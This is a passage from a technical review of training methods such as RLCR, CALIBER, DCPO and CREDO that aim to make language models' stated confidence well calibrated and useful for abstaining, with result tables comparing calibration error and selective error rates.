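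Supervised training can also collapse a model's stated confidence to nearly a single value. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to state a recalibrated P(True) as its confidence, and two of the three resulting models stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. A 75% confidence cutoff would therefore withhold nearly all of those models' answers. The same method produced 14 different values in Qwen2.5-7B, and a 75% cutoff on those values scored better than always abstaining.

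### Calibration rewards and whether they reach abstention

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) has the model state a confidence after its answer. Its reward is the one Wu and colleagues obtained by averaging over all confidence thresholds. When an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward, which is then p², by stating p. It therefore can't gain by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them.

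RLCR generally improves calibration. In the experiment by Finlay and colleagues, it lowered the 7B model's ECE on GPQA to 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the correctness reward alone. Their own method, CALIBER, lowered it to 0.09. CALIBER has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. It trains the first number to match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to match whether the current answer is right. On SimpleQA, where the model got only about 5% of the answers right, ECE was still 0.55 with RLCR and 0.30 with CALIBER.

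A low ECE isn't enough for abstention, though. Another method in the same experiment, which elicits confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on math but an AUROC of 0.508, apparently because the model stated almost the same confidence for every answer.

The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is mixed. Ma and colleagues report 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024 with RLCR, compared with 40.0% with GRPO. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training goals in an overconfident model, since making correct replies more likely also favors high confidence. Their alternative, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the answer and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence, and its accuracy was 41.6%. But on the math tests of Wang, Luo and colleagues, RLCR was slightly more accurate than correctness-only training.

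Those researchers address the narrow range of values by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. They replace the confidence stated in each of its replies with the average of the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that reply, and they include equal numbers of examples at each confidence value. The model learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the correct ones. Adding this stage before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tests, most of them factual. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on math but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other tests.

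CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, reserves two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, instead of having the model write a number. It measures confidence as the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the combined probability of both. This gives a continuous value that the researchers can train directly toward the outcome. They also give more weight in training to answers whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence.

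The next table shows the share of released answers that were wrong when a program kept only the most confident 50% or 80%. The last column gives the number of cutoffs available on math and on code.

| Training | Math, 50% | Math, 80% | Code, 50% | Code, 80% | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 7.3% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 34.8% | 21 and 17 |
| RLCR | 4.8% | 9.0% | 19.1% | 39.2% | 15 and 12 |
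| DCPO | 4.2% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 32.1% | 22 and 10 |
| CREDO | 1.4% | 3.8% | 11.5% | 31.4% | 372 and 932 |

RLCR's better calibration gave it little advantage here. At 80% coverage, its error rate was no lower than GRPO's, probably because it also answered fewer questions correctly. CREDO did best throughout, partly because it was more accurate and ranked its answers better. On code, half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so releasing only the top 10% would mean choosing among those answers at random.

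In this test, the gains improved selective answering when a program did the selecting. The model itself always answered, so the results don't show whether it would say "I don't know" more sensibly. Improving stated confidence may not change the model's decisions much. In ten of Moon's checkpoints, the models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

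### Three causes of disagreement

If training makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated but the model abstains less, a shifted threshold could explain the change. The model may rank its answers as well as before but require less confidence to give one, or its confidence may have risen on every question. In either case, the risk-coverage curve stays the same, and a new cutoff or temperature scaling can correct the shift. Preference optimization had a similar effect on multiple-choice probabilities.

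Losing ranking information is more serious because no cutoff can restore it. In *CALIBER*, the 7B model's stated confidence on math lost this information after correctness-only training. Another signal may still carry it, as the digit probabilities partly did, so researchers should compare AUROC across signals before concluding that the model has lost it.

A reasoning model's stated confidence and its decision to abstain may also disagree because they concern different answers. The model writes a new chain of thought each time, so it may state 90% confidence in one answer and abstain after a chain that led to another. Researchers can test for this by keeping the reasoning and answer fixed and asking the model only whether to give that answer. Some disagreement may still remain, since token probability and stated confidence each help to predict abstention independently of the other.

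The corrections in the table depend on which of these problems is present.

| Reading | What training rewards | What distorts it | Which correction works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Outcome-based training rewards the right answer, whatever its probability | Preference optimization sharpens it; after reasoning, the answer token repeats the conclusion | Temperature scaling if the order is intact; a loss on the answer token reduces overconfidence |
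| Stated confidence | Nothing, unless the reward includes a calibration term | The model writes a few high values for right and wrong answers alike | Calibration rewards, preferably after fine-tuning on a wide range of values, or a trained readout such as CREDO |
| Abstention | The same as a wrong answer, unless errors carry a penalty | The prompt's wording, and training in which nearly every example ends in an answer | A cutoff outside the model, set with labeled questions similar to those it will receive |
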